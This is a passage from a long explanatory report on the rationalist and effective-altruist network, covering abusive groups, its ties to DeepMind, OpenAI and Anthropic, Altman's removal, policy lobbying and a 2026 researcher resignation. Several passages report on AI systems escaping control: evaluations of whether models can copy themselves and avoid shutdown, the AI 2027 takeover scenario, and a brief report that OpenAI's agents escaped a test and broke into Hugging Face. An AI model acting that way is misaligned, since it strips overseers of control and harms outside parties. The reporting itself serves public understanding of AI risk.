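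The group came out of the rationalist community. LaSota moved in Bay Area rationalist circles and wrote in their vocabulary. But by November 2019, three years before the first of the deaths, relations were so bad that police arrested her and three others during a protest outside a CFAR reunion. After that, the community's usual substitutes for authority, such as bans from events, were of little use against people who had stopped attending. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

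Brennan thinks the violence followed from the group's beliefs, in particular from an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. This policy deters only people who know about it and are free to leave you alone, since they gain nothing by threatening someone who will fight back at any cost. But a landlord may not know about it, and a police officer making a traffic stop may have to carry on regardless, so the policy produces a fight that both sides lose.

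Many scholars of abusive groups think that beliefs matter less than isolation, lack of sleep and manipulation. Snyder's case is Brennan's best evidence against this view, since LaSota had little opportunity to isolate or exhaust someone she barely knew. But it is only one case, and no jury has decided it. Brennan acknowledges that the Zizians have no former members who could explain the group from inside, and the Pennsylvania prosecutor would not guess at a motive for the Zajko killings.

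### Is the whole community a cult?

Critics sometimes call the whole community a cult. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in Communist China, proposed three signs of a cult: a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, coercive persuasion, and the exploitation of members by the leader and those around him.

Yudkowsky is the closest thing rationalists have to a leader, but he has kept out of most community-building, and they regularly contradict him in public without losing their place in the community. Many people found the community through his writing. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought his Sequences contained the raw material for a cult, because they seem to promise that a few people can learn to think better and then save the world.

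Coercive persuasion requires a good deal of control over people's lives. Most people who answered LessWrong's 2024 survey had never been to one of its meetups. Nobody controls where these readers sleep or whom they talk to, and they can stop reading whenever they like. But someone in Berkeley whose employer, housemates and partner all belong to the network may risk losing their job, home and relationship if they leave. That makes mistreatment easier to get away with, as it does in many small towns and university departments.

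Individuals have been credibly accused of exploitation, and wealthy donors have great influence over other people's careers. But nobody has shown that the community as a whole exists to serve its leaders, and it would be difficult to say who those leaders are. The wider community therefore fairly clearly does not meet all three of Lifton's criteria for a cult. Black Lotus, as its former members describe it, does. Leverage is harder to classify because former members describe coercive sessions in some research groups but no single wrongdoer.

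It is unclear whether these communities produce more abusive groups than others do. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anybody else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional", and a murder with a philosophical justification does get far more attention than other murders. But a community that attracts lonely people, tells them the world may end and encourages them to distrust ordinary experts could easily have a higher rate of abusive groups.

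Nobody has the figures to decide between these views. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, some of them apparently harmless. Suppose 200 people passed through them. That would be 4% of the community if it consists of the 5,000 people most involved, but 0.2% if it includes 100,000 blog readers. Comparing these rates with those for start-ups, churches or yoga schools would also be difficult, because nobody knows how many abusive groups those have produced or how many people to divide by. Researchers could start by asking the same questions about mistreatment of people who attended rationalist events and people who attended, say, other Burning Man camps. They would have to find the people who had left, who are the hardest to reach and probably have the most to report.

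## How the network shaped AI companies

AI companies have boards that can dismiss people and chief executives who can give orders, unlike the communities around them. People from the network funded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic early, sat on boards and took jobs there, often because they hoped to make a dangerous technology safer.

### DeepMind

In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money for DeepMind, a London start-up that had no product and intended to build general AI. Few investors would have taken that goal seriously. Legg spoke at that year's Singularity Summit, and he and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of the summit's backers, at a party at Thiel's house. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, who had been persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays that AI was dangerous, also invested early, partly to have a say about safety.

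DeepMind's founders shared some of this worry. Legg told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011 that he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise to set up an ethics board and keep their technology out of military use. Google never published the ethics board's membership, and in 2021 it turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. The early investors who had helped DeepMind get started had no vote on what Google did with it.

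### OpenAI's $30 million grant

According to Elon Musk, OpenAI grew out of an argument about whether machines should replace people. Musk later sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. He testified in 2026 that Google co-founder Larry Page had told him it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity if AI itself survived. *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* quotes Musk as saying, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'"

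Musk had an interest in telling the story this way, but the network's ideas were certainly circulating at the time. He and Sam Altman publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who feared their work, and Musk then gave $10 million for safety research. That December he, Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that would compete with Google and spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Scott Alexander objected on his blog that if AI is dangerous, sharing it with everyone means giving it to careless people too.

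Open Philanthropy had similar doubts but came to think OpenAI's position had moved closer to its own. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the partnership mattered more than the money. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger arrangement. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week, argue for alignment research, and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, a leading AI company would have far more influence than any group working only on risk.

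Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Such ties helped the organisations communicate but made it harder for Open Philanthropy to judge OpenAI impartially.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant to OpenAI was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained the endorsement of a leading funder of safety work. It is hard to say what Open Philanthropy got in return. In a later EA Forum discussion, one participant recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them.

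### Anthropic and its trust

The network has much closer ties to Anthropic. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021. Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors, and FTX invested later. Karnofsky gave up his OpenAI board seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, his wife, was now helping to run a competitor.

Anthropic's founders wanted some protection against their investors, so they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no stake in the profits but hold a special class of shares that lets them choose a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. In early 2025 the trustees were Zach Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director at GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity GiveWell had long supported.

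This formally gave people from the network great power over Anthropic. But in 2024 and 2025 the trustees chose as directors Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, two technology executives whom any start-up might have wanted on its board. Anthropic's rules also allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent, so the trustees had reason to avoid a fight they might lose, as OpenAI's directors had lost theirs in 2023.

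### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had six members, so the dismissal needed four votes. Altman was back within five days.

| Director who voted for removal | Ties to the network |
|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Former Open Philanthropy employee; worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded |
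| Tasha McCauley | Former trustee of Effective Ventures |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former colleague of Moskovitz at Facebook; no known role in effective altruism |
| Ilya Sutskever | No known role in effective altruism; co-led a safety team at OpenAI |

Investors quickly blamed effective altruism for Altman's removal. Fortune (2023) quoted Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, who complained about the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". But Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without the other two directors who voted for it, and one of those, Sutskever, had wanted him gone for at least a year.

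Sutskever explained his part under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He was hardly acting as Toner's ally, since he had at one point supported removing her from the board and had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for her to publish an article in autumn 2023 that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic.

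Other witnesses at Musk's trial in 2026 described similar problems with Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner blamed a "pattern of behavior" concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight. She also testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. McCauley testified that directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. Altman denied being dishonest.

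These accounts are less independent than they look. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and he did not speak to the other people he named as witnesses in his memo. In the memo, he accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted at the deposition that he knew about this only second-hand, and said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters.

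OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. That counts against the popular story that effective altruists fired Altman to slow AI down. But the summary does not clear him of misleading the previous board, and it says that board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require it to. The two explanations overlap, because a question about safety review can also be a question about honesty.

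The directors failed mainly because they could remove Altman but had no control over the people and companies OpenAI needed. Microsoft, which supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, when many were about to sell shares at a high price. The directors gave almost no details of what Altman had done, so employees had little reason to side with them. Sutskever had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way", but he soon signed the letter asking for Altman's return. He later said he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Sutskever, Toner told executives during the crisis that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This was a defensible reading of a charity's purpose, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs depended on the company.

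Sutskever also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly rejected this, saying she had not arranged the call and that the other directors did not support a merger either. Neither account suggests that anyone dismissed Altman to merge the companies.

Toner and McCauley left the board as part of the settlement. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that their replacements lacked the same safety experience. Piedmont Exedra reports that OpenAI later dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which Sutskever had led. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 because he had filed it too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether Altman had been honest.

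### From a forum post to a company policy

The network has had more lasting influence through the staff of safety teams, many of whom wrote for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before a company hired them. They arrive with problems they have argued about for years, and sometimes with a proposal managers can adopt.

In July 2022 Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher then at the Alignment Research Center, asked LessWrong's readers to help test language models for dangerous abilities. Her team wanted to know whether a model could gain money and computing power, copy itself and avoid being shut down. By early 2023 the team was testing GPT-4 and Claude before their release, with the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic.

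In September 2023 Barnes's group, now METR, described "responsible scaling policies", which were meant to make companies decide how to respond to a bad result before a test produced one. In such a policy, a company states which abilities would make a model too dangerous for its current safeguards. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, the company would need better security and stronger filters before going further. Anthropic published a policy that month, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own versions within eight months. All three covered a model's ability to act autonomously, the subject of the original tests.

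Under the policy, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such weapons. But Anthropic had written the policy itself and could change it. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping while competitors continued would not make the world safer.

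Safety teams likewise depend on their employers for resources. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. An EA Forum user pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 0.1% of what it had in 2027. The team did not last the full four years.

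### Keeping the label at a distance

Companies that hire from the network have become reluctant to say so. Before OpenAI's 2023 crisis, a company spokesperson said that none of its directors were effective altruists. In a 2025 *Wired* article, Daniela Amodei distanced herself from the term, and Amanda Askell, who helps shape Claude's character, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

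The EA Forum post that disputed these remarks pointed out that Askell and Dario Amodei were both early signatories of Giving What We Can's pledge, and that Dario had written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. A commenter quoted Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding page, which said that she and Karnofsky were "both excited about effective altruism".

Other readers thought it unfair to quote a wedding page. One, who recruits for effective altruist organisations, said several people had turned down senior jobs because they did not want the forum picking over their private lives. Another replied that the leaders of a company that may change the world should expect more scrutiny than an ordinary colleague. The page shows that her earlier enthusiasm was real, though people can change their minds in eight years.

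The evasiveness is understandable after FTX and the OpenAI crisis, but it has drawbacks. One reader compared the movement to a common pasture. If companies take staff and money from it without admitting that it helped them, other people will see less reason to maintain it. The evasiveness also lets opponents present ordinary connections as secrets. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's own lawyer asked him about a series of links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to Anthropic, the company of Karnofsky's wife. The links were real, but they did not explain why Sutskever and D'Angelo had voted as they did.

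### Would utilitarians give the world to AI?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised Musk's company xAI, thinks these connections are dangerous because of the moral views that come with them. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about total utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise the sum of well-being across all sentient creatures.

Hendrycks argues that because utilitarianism is impartial between species, AIs' pleasure would count as much as humans' if AIs can feel it. AIs might also get more pleasure from the same amount of energy, and there could be far more of them. A strict utilitarian should then give them nearly all resources, even if humans died out as a result. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

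He accepts that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse human extinction, but he fears that some might risk it. Even if voters decided to keep humans in charge, some employees might release their AI because they believed that it had better values than any government and that human control would waste an enormous amount of future happiness.

The essay got a mixed reception among effective altruists. The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* recommended it as well informed and told readers to have an answer ready. Commenters replied that their movement is almost obsessed with preventing extinction, and that an AI nobody has learned to control would pursue arbitrary goals, not happiness. A utilitarian who hopes for a universe of happy machines therefore has as much reason as anyone to fear a takeover by AI with other goals. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians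 would welcome any AI takeover, but it does not address Hendrycks's case, in which the employees are convinced that their AI has the right values.

His evidence that many employees think this way is thin. He relies partly on who married or lived with whom, but people who live together can hold different ethical views. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with humanity being replaced by morally superior machines. That is one person's guess about the whole industry, and it does not show that effective altruists are more likely to hold the view.

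Hendrycks's remedy has problems too. He thinks that once AI can do most AI research, the US government might block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats". Officials would have to judge employees by their moral philosophy, which people can easily hide. Requiring outside approval before any small group can release a powerful model would protect the public just as well, and would also stop someone acting out of greed or a belief in natural selection.

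### Did people who feared AI speed it up?

Critics more often accuse the network of helping to create the race it feared. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the early history of DeepMind and OpenAI partly supports his claim.

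Safety research also shaped the companies. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Dario Amodei and others showed that a system could learn a task from people who repeatedly chose the better of two attempts. They wanted to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, a product that millions of people wanted.

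The usual defence of AI companies is that somebody else would have built advanced AI with less care. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the companies are wrong to believe this, and that governments could prevent the race by controlling the computer chips and energy it requires. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI. Both groups hoped to be more careful, but their companies also added to the competition.

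Still, much of the progress did not depend on the network. University researchers in Toronto set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, and a team at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Advanced AI would very probably have arrived without Thiel's party or Karnofsky's board seat, but it is harder to say when. Google had capable chatbots before November 2022 but released one to the public only under pressure from ChatGPT's success. Anthropic had also held back an early version of Claude that summer, partly because it feared starting a race. The rush by other companies after ChatGPT is therefore only weak evidence that they would have moved as fast without it.

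The effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 depends on whether OpenAI could have replaced the money. A defender of the grant, who had reread correspondence from the time, argued on the EA Forum that OpenAI would simply have raised its next round sooner. A critic modeled AI research as a series of attempts that each cost $1 million and have a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. OpenAI received roughly $135 million in donations as a non-profit, which in this model gives it a 74% chance of at least one breakthrough, compared with 65% without the grant. If another donor or investor would have supplied the same sum, the grant made no difference to those odds. The defender's view is plausible, given OpenAI's wealthy founders, but Musk was about to withdraw his support, and OpenAI did not receive Microsoft's first billion until 2019.

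Even if the network sped up AI development, it might still have lowered the overall risk by making the leading companies more careful. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and the network brought advanced AI forward by two years. Its members' work inside the companies would then have had to lower that chance by more than two points to reduce the risk overall. The spread of safety policies is some evidence that their work did reduce the danger, while the dissolved teams at OpenAI suggest that such gains are easy to lose. Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic to encourage caution, has publicly doubted whether that strategy works, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking every laboratory to pause.

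## Influence on governments and public debate

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without breaking any law. Many people in the network had expected companies to do this and had spent years trying to get governments to set the rules. They placed specialists in government offices, paid for research, helped write bills and backed candidates. They also tried to alarm the public, because politicians rarely act on dangers that voters don't know about.

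### Staff and research for governments

Members of Congress have small staffs, and few staffers know much about AI. Outside organisations lend them "fellows", specialists whom the organisations pay to work in an office for about a year. American scientific societies have done this since the 1970s. Open Philanthropy began paying for technology fellows in 2021, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a charity it funds, later ran a larger programme. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's fellows were working in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for congressional committees that deal with technology.

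Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, has to publish its grants. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, covering July 2022 to June 2023, includes these:

| Recipient | Stated purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, a think tank | General support (four grants) | $26.7 million |
| Horizon Institute | General support | $11.8 million |
| Should We Studio | Educational content on effective altruist concepts | $1.2 million |
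| Rational Animations | Videos on effective altruist topics | $1 million |
| 11 technology policy fellows | Stipends | $0.9 million |

RAND and Horizon alone received 12% of the $321 million the foundation gave away that year, though RAND works on many subjects besides AI.

The foundation declared on its tax return that it had not tried to influence legislation. American tax law penalises private foundations that lobby, but lets them pay for research or a fellow's salary. The return also lists an organisation under the same control, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is a type of non-profit that is allowed to lobby.

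One of the 11 fellows was Max Katz, who received $59,025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp point out that the fellowship placed him with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 and that Heinrich then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp take this as proof of a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, so he would have been an obvious choice without Katz. In their main product, a "roadmap" published in May 2024, the four senators asked for $32 billion a year in research spending and proposed few firm limits on AI companies, so if longtermists had captured the process, they gained little from it.

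A subtler worry is that a funder can influence what a senator hears without giving a fellow orders, by selecting people who already share its concerns. Technology companies have used the same method, and Microsoft and Google have helped pay for AI fellows in Congress.

RAND was more closely involved in writing rules. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and was the first director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy set up with $55 million. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

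The network's influence in Britain has lasted longer. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a new AI taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay against the race to "God-like AI". His advisers included Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who had come to fear AI after a long academic career; and senior security officials. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and is now the AI Security Institute. It tests leading models, much as Christiano's organisation had begun to do with a handful of staff.

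### Bills and elections

California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and the lobbying arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness led to a catastrophe.

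OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Opponents noticed that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing, and he gave up his stake. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it singled out expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

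A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by Wiener. It requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and new liability, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a very small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. The defeated bill probably helped the later ones by getting legislators used to the subject, but companies were also much more willing to accept rules that mostly required them to publish documents.

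The network's first big election campaign failed. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's political committee spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher who wanted to prevent pandemics and was running for Congress in Oregon. Flynn lost the Democratic primary by about two to one, and local voters had reason to wonder why a cryptocurrency billionaire was so interested in their district.

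By 2026 both sides were spending heavily. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic is a company with its own interests, so its donation is a poor measure of what effective altruists themselves will fund.

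### Persuading the public

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known public statement on AI risk, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign for people who would have disagreed about what to do next. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September.

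*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes the next few years month by month, as an AI company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI after losing confidence in the company, wrote it with four others, including Scott Alexander. Readers can choose between two endings, and in one the AI kills nearly everyone. Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it, and a video about it from 80,000 Hours has had millions of views. The story format makes an abstract argument easy to follow, but a long chain of vivid events also feels more probable than it is. Rationalists warn each other about this error, which is called the conjunction fallacy.

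That September, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list and brought MIRI's case for an international halt to people who did not read LessWrong.

Funders also helped journalists cover the subject. Open Philanthropy recommended $999,000 for the Tarbell Fellowship, a one-year programme for early-career journalists interested in AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. It recommended another $288,000 for an AI Safety Communications Centre that connects journalists with experts, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*.

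Polls show no clear effect from any of this. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. The extinction statement was published in that period, but those were also ChatGPT's first months. In June 2025, shortly after *AI 2027* came out, the figure was 50%. People who read the scenario or the book may have changed their minds, but there were too few of them to move a national poll.

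Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments, published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but participants remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The study measured reactions within a single survey, so it cannot show whether the worry lasts.

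### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, reached more people than all of these campaigns with seven posts on X announcing his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

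Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's argument more fully in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who see the danger carry on, he argued, because they fear a rival will get there first. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

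His accusation was about the race itself. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected a company under such pressure to cut corners eventually. He had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Other people had resigned with much the same warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how widely their posts spread. The figure for Coxon comes from *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

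| Resignation | Company | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Anthropic | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Anthropic | 169 million by 13 September |

(X counts how often it displays a post, so 169 million views means considerably fewer people.)

Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which, as paddo points out, Anthropic would keep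 building.

Their claims differed. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, less than four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers ten years. Some reports obscured this difference by giving Hubinger's figure as the risk "this decade". Amodei agreed about the danger but could still reject Coxon's conclusion about what the company should do.

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

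Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference in reach. American opinion turned against new data centres in early 2026, and by September 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) also cites fears about jobs and Hubinger's quick reply, which made the warning seem more serious.

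Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can start by accident and spreads true warnings as readily as false ones, so the 169 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

### Coxon's earlier ties

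Ben Goertzel, the AI developer who had rejected Yudkowsky's case for alarm in 2010, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) that Coxon was a committed effective altruist who joined the companies to change them from inside, then timed his departure with the help of a network that knew how to handle the media. Goertzel rejects the public account of Coxon as an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his own work.

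According to a *Wall Street Journal* profile cited in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, Coxon spent his formative years in London's rationalist circles. Goertzel adds that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change how politics works, and that the college had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds.

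Goertzel also mentions a scholarship of $20,159, but treats the exact figure as gossip because he thought the records were no longer public. Good Ventures' return is still public, and it lists a Jacob Coxon with exactly that sum, for research under its "long-term future scholarship program". The return gives the foundation's own address for every individual, so only the name suggests that this is the same Coxon, though his years among London's rationalists make a coincidence unlikely. The grant was not unusual, as about 35 people received money under the same heading that year, in amounts from $1,600 to $114,050. It probably belonged to a programme that, according to Longterm Wiki's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future*, offered about $4.8 million to people early in their careers.

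The rest of Goertzel's account is inference. 80,000 Hours has advised people to work at AI companies, but Goertzel has no evidence that Coxon took a job on its advice. Coxon's work also counts against the idea that he was an infiltrator, since he spent his three years making models more capable, and Gizmodo reports that he worked on GPT-4o. Goertzel concedes that the fear "seems heartfelt".

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, considers the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which he abbreviates as ERL) a mixture of absurd ideas, and it gives him pause that so many people who fear AI hold them. But he adds that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

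Marshall's caveat is right about arguments. If Coxon claims that competition makes companies careless, anyone can examine that claim without knowing his background. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence would be just as important even if a foundation had paid for Coxon's whole education.

Many readers took the resignation as evidence of what Coxon had seen inside the companies. If someone arrived unworried and left terrified, that would be good evidence that the inside looks frightening, but someone who arrived worried might have left in alarm whatever they saw. Goertzel is therefore right that the scholarship and the London years belonged in the story. They make the resignation weaker evidence for outsiders, but they do not affect the strength of the argument.

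### A campaign or a shared belief?

Coxon planned some of the publicity. Gizmodo reports that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. But he could have contacted the newspaper on his own, and friends reading a draft does not amount to a campaign. Goertzel's charge would be true only if an organisation had chosen the date, arranged the colleagues' replies or paid for the result.

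Most of the evidence he offers would look the same whether or not anyone had coordinated the support for Coxon. People who had read the same essays and worried about the same danger for years would agree with Coxon in public even if nobody had asked them to. The grants for journalism and communications are real, but the two described above date from 2023 and were already in place when Leike and Sharma resigned. Their posts got 6.1 million and 1 million views. The grants therefore cannot explain the difference between their reception and Coxon's, unless the network made a special effort for Coxon that it had not made for them.

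Other evidence could separate the two explanations:

- Messages from before 8 September would be the most direct, especially if a funder or a publicity firm had discussed the date or seen the colleagues' replies in advance.
- A job or grant that somebody promised Coxon before he resigned would count for a good deal. He told *Time* that he hoped to do work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, so a grant that came afterwards would prove little.
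- X's records could show who spread the posts in the first hour. Accounts run by the network's organisations, posting similar words within minutes, would suggest preparation, whereas a few large accounts with no connection to it would suggest luck.

Nobody has published any of this. The public evidence fits shared belief slightly better than coordination, because Hubinger and Coxon disagree about when the world will end, and an organiser would presumably have had them give the same date. Still, if effective altruists did help Coxon prepare, they did what most campaigners do, and only hiding it would be wrong.

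### A lobby for regulation?

Officials and investors who want less regulation describe the whole network as a lobby. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to suit themselves, for instance by making them too expensive for small competitors to follow.

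After Coxon's resignation, the commentator Kevin Bass turned this into a theory of the entire network. Bass (2026) claims that the value of Good Ventures' shares in Anthropic grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He argues that because the foundation funds so many safety organisations, they all need Anthropic to succeed. On his account, the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", and each rise in the share price funds more alarm about AI and more demand for regulation.

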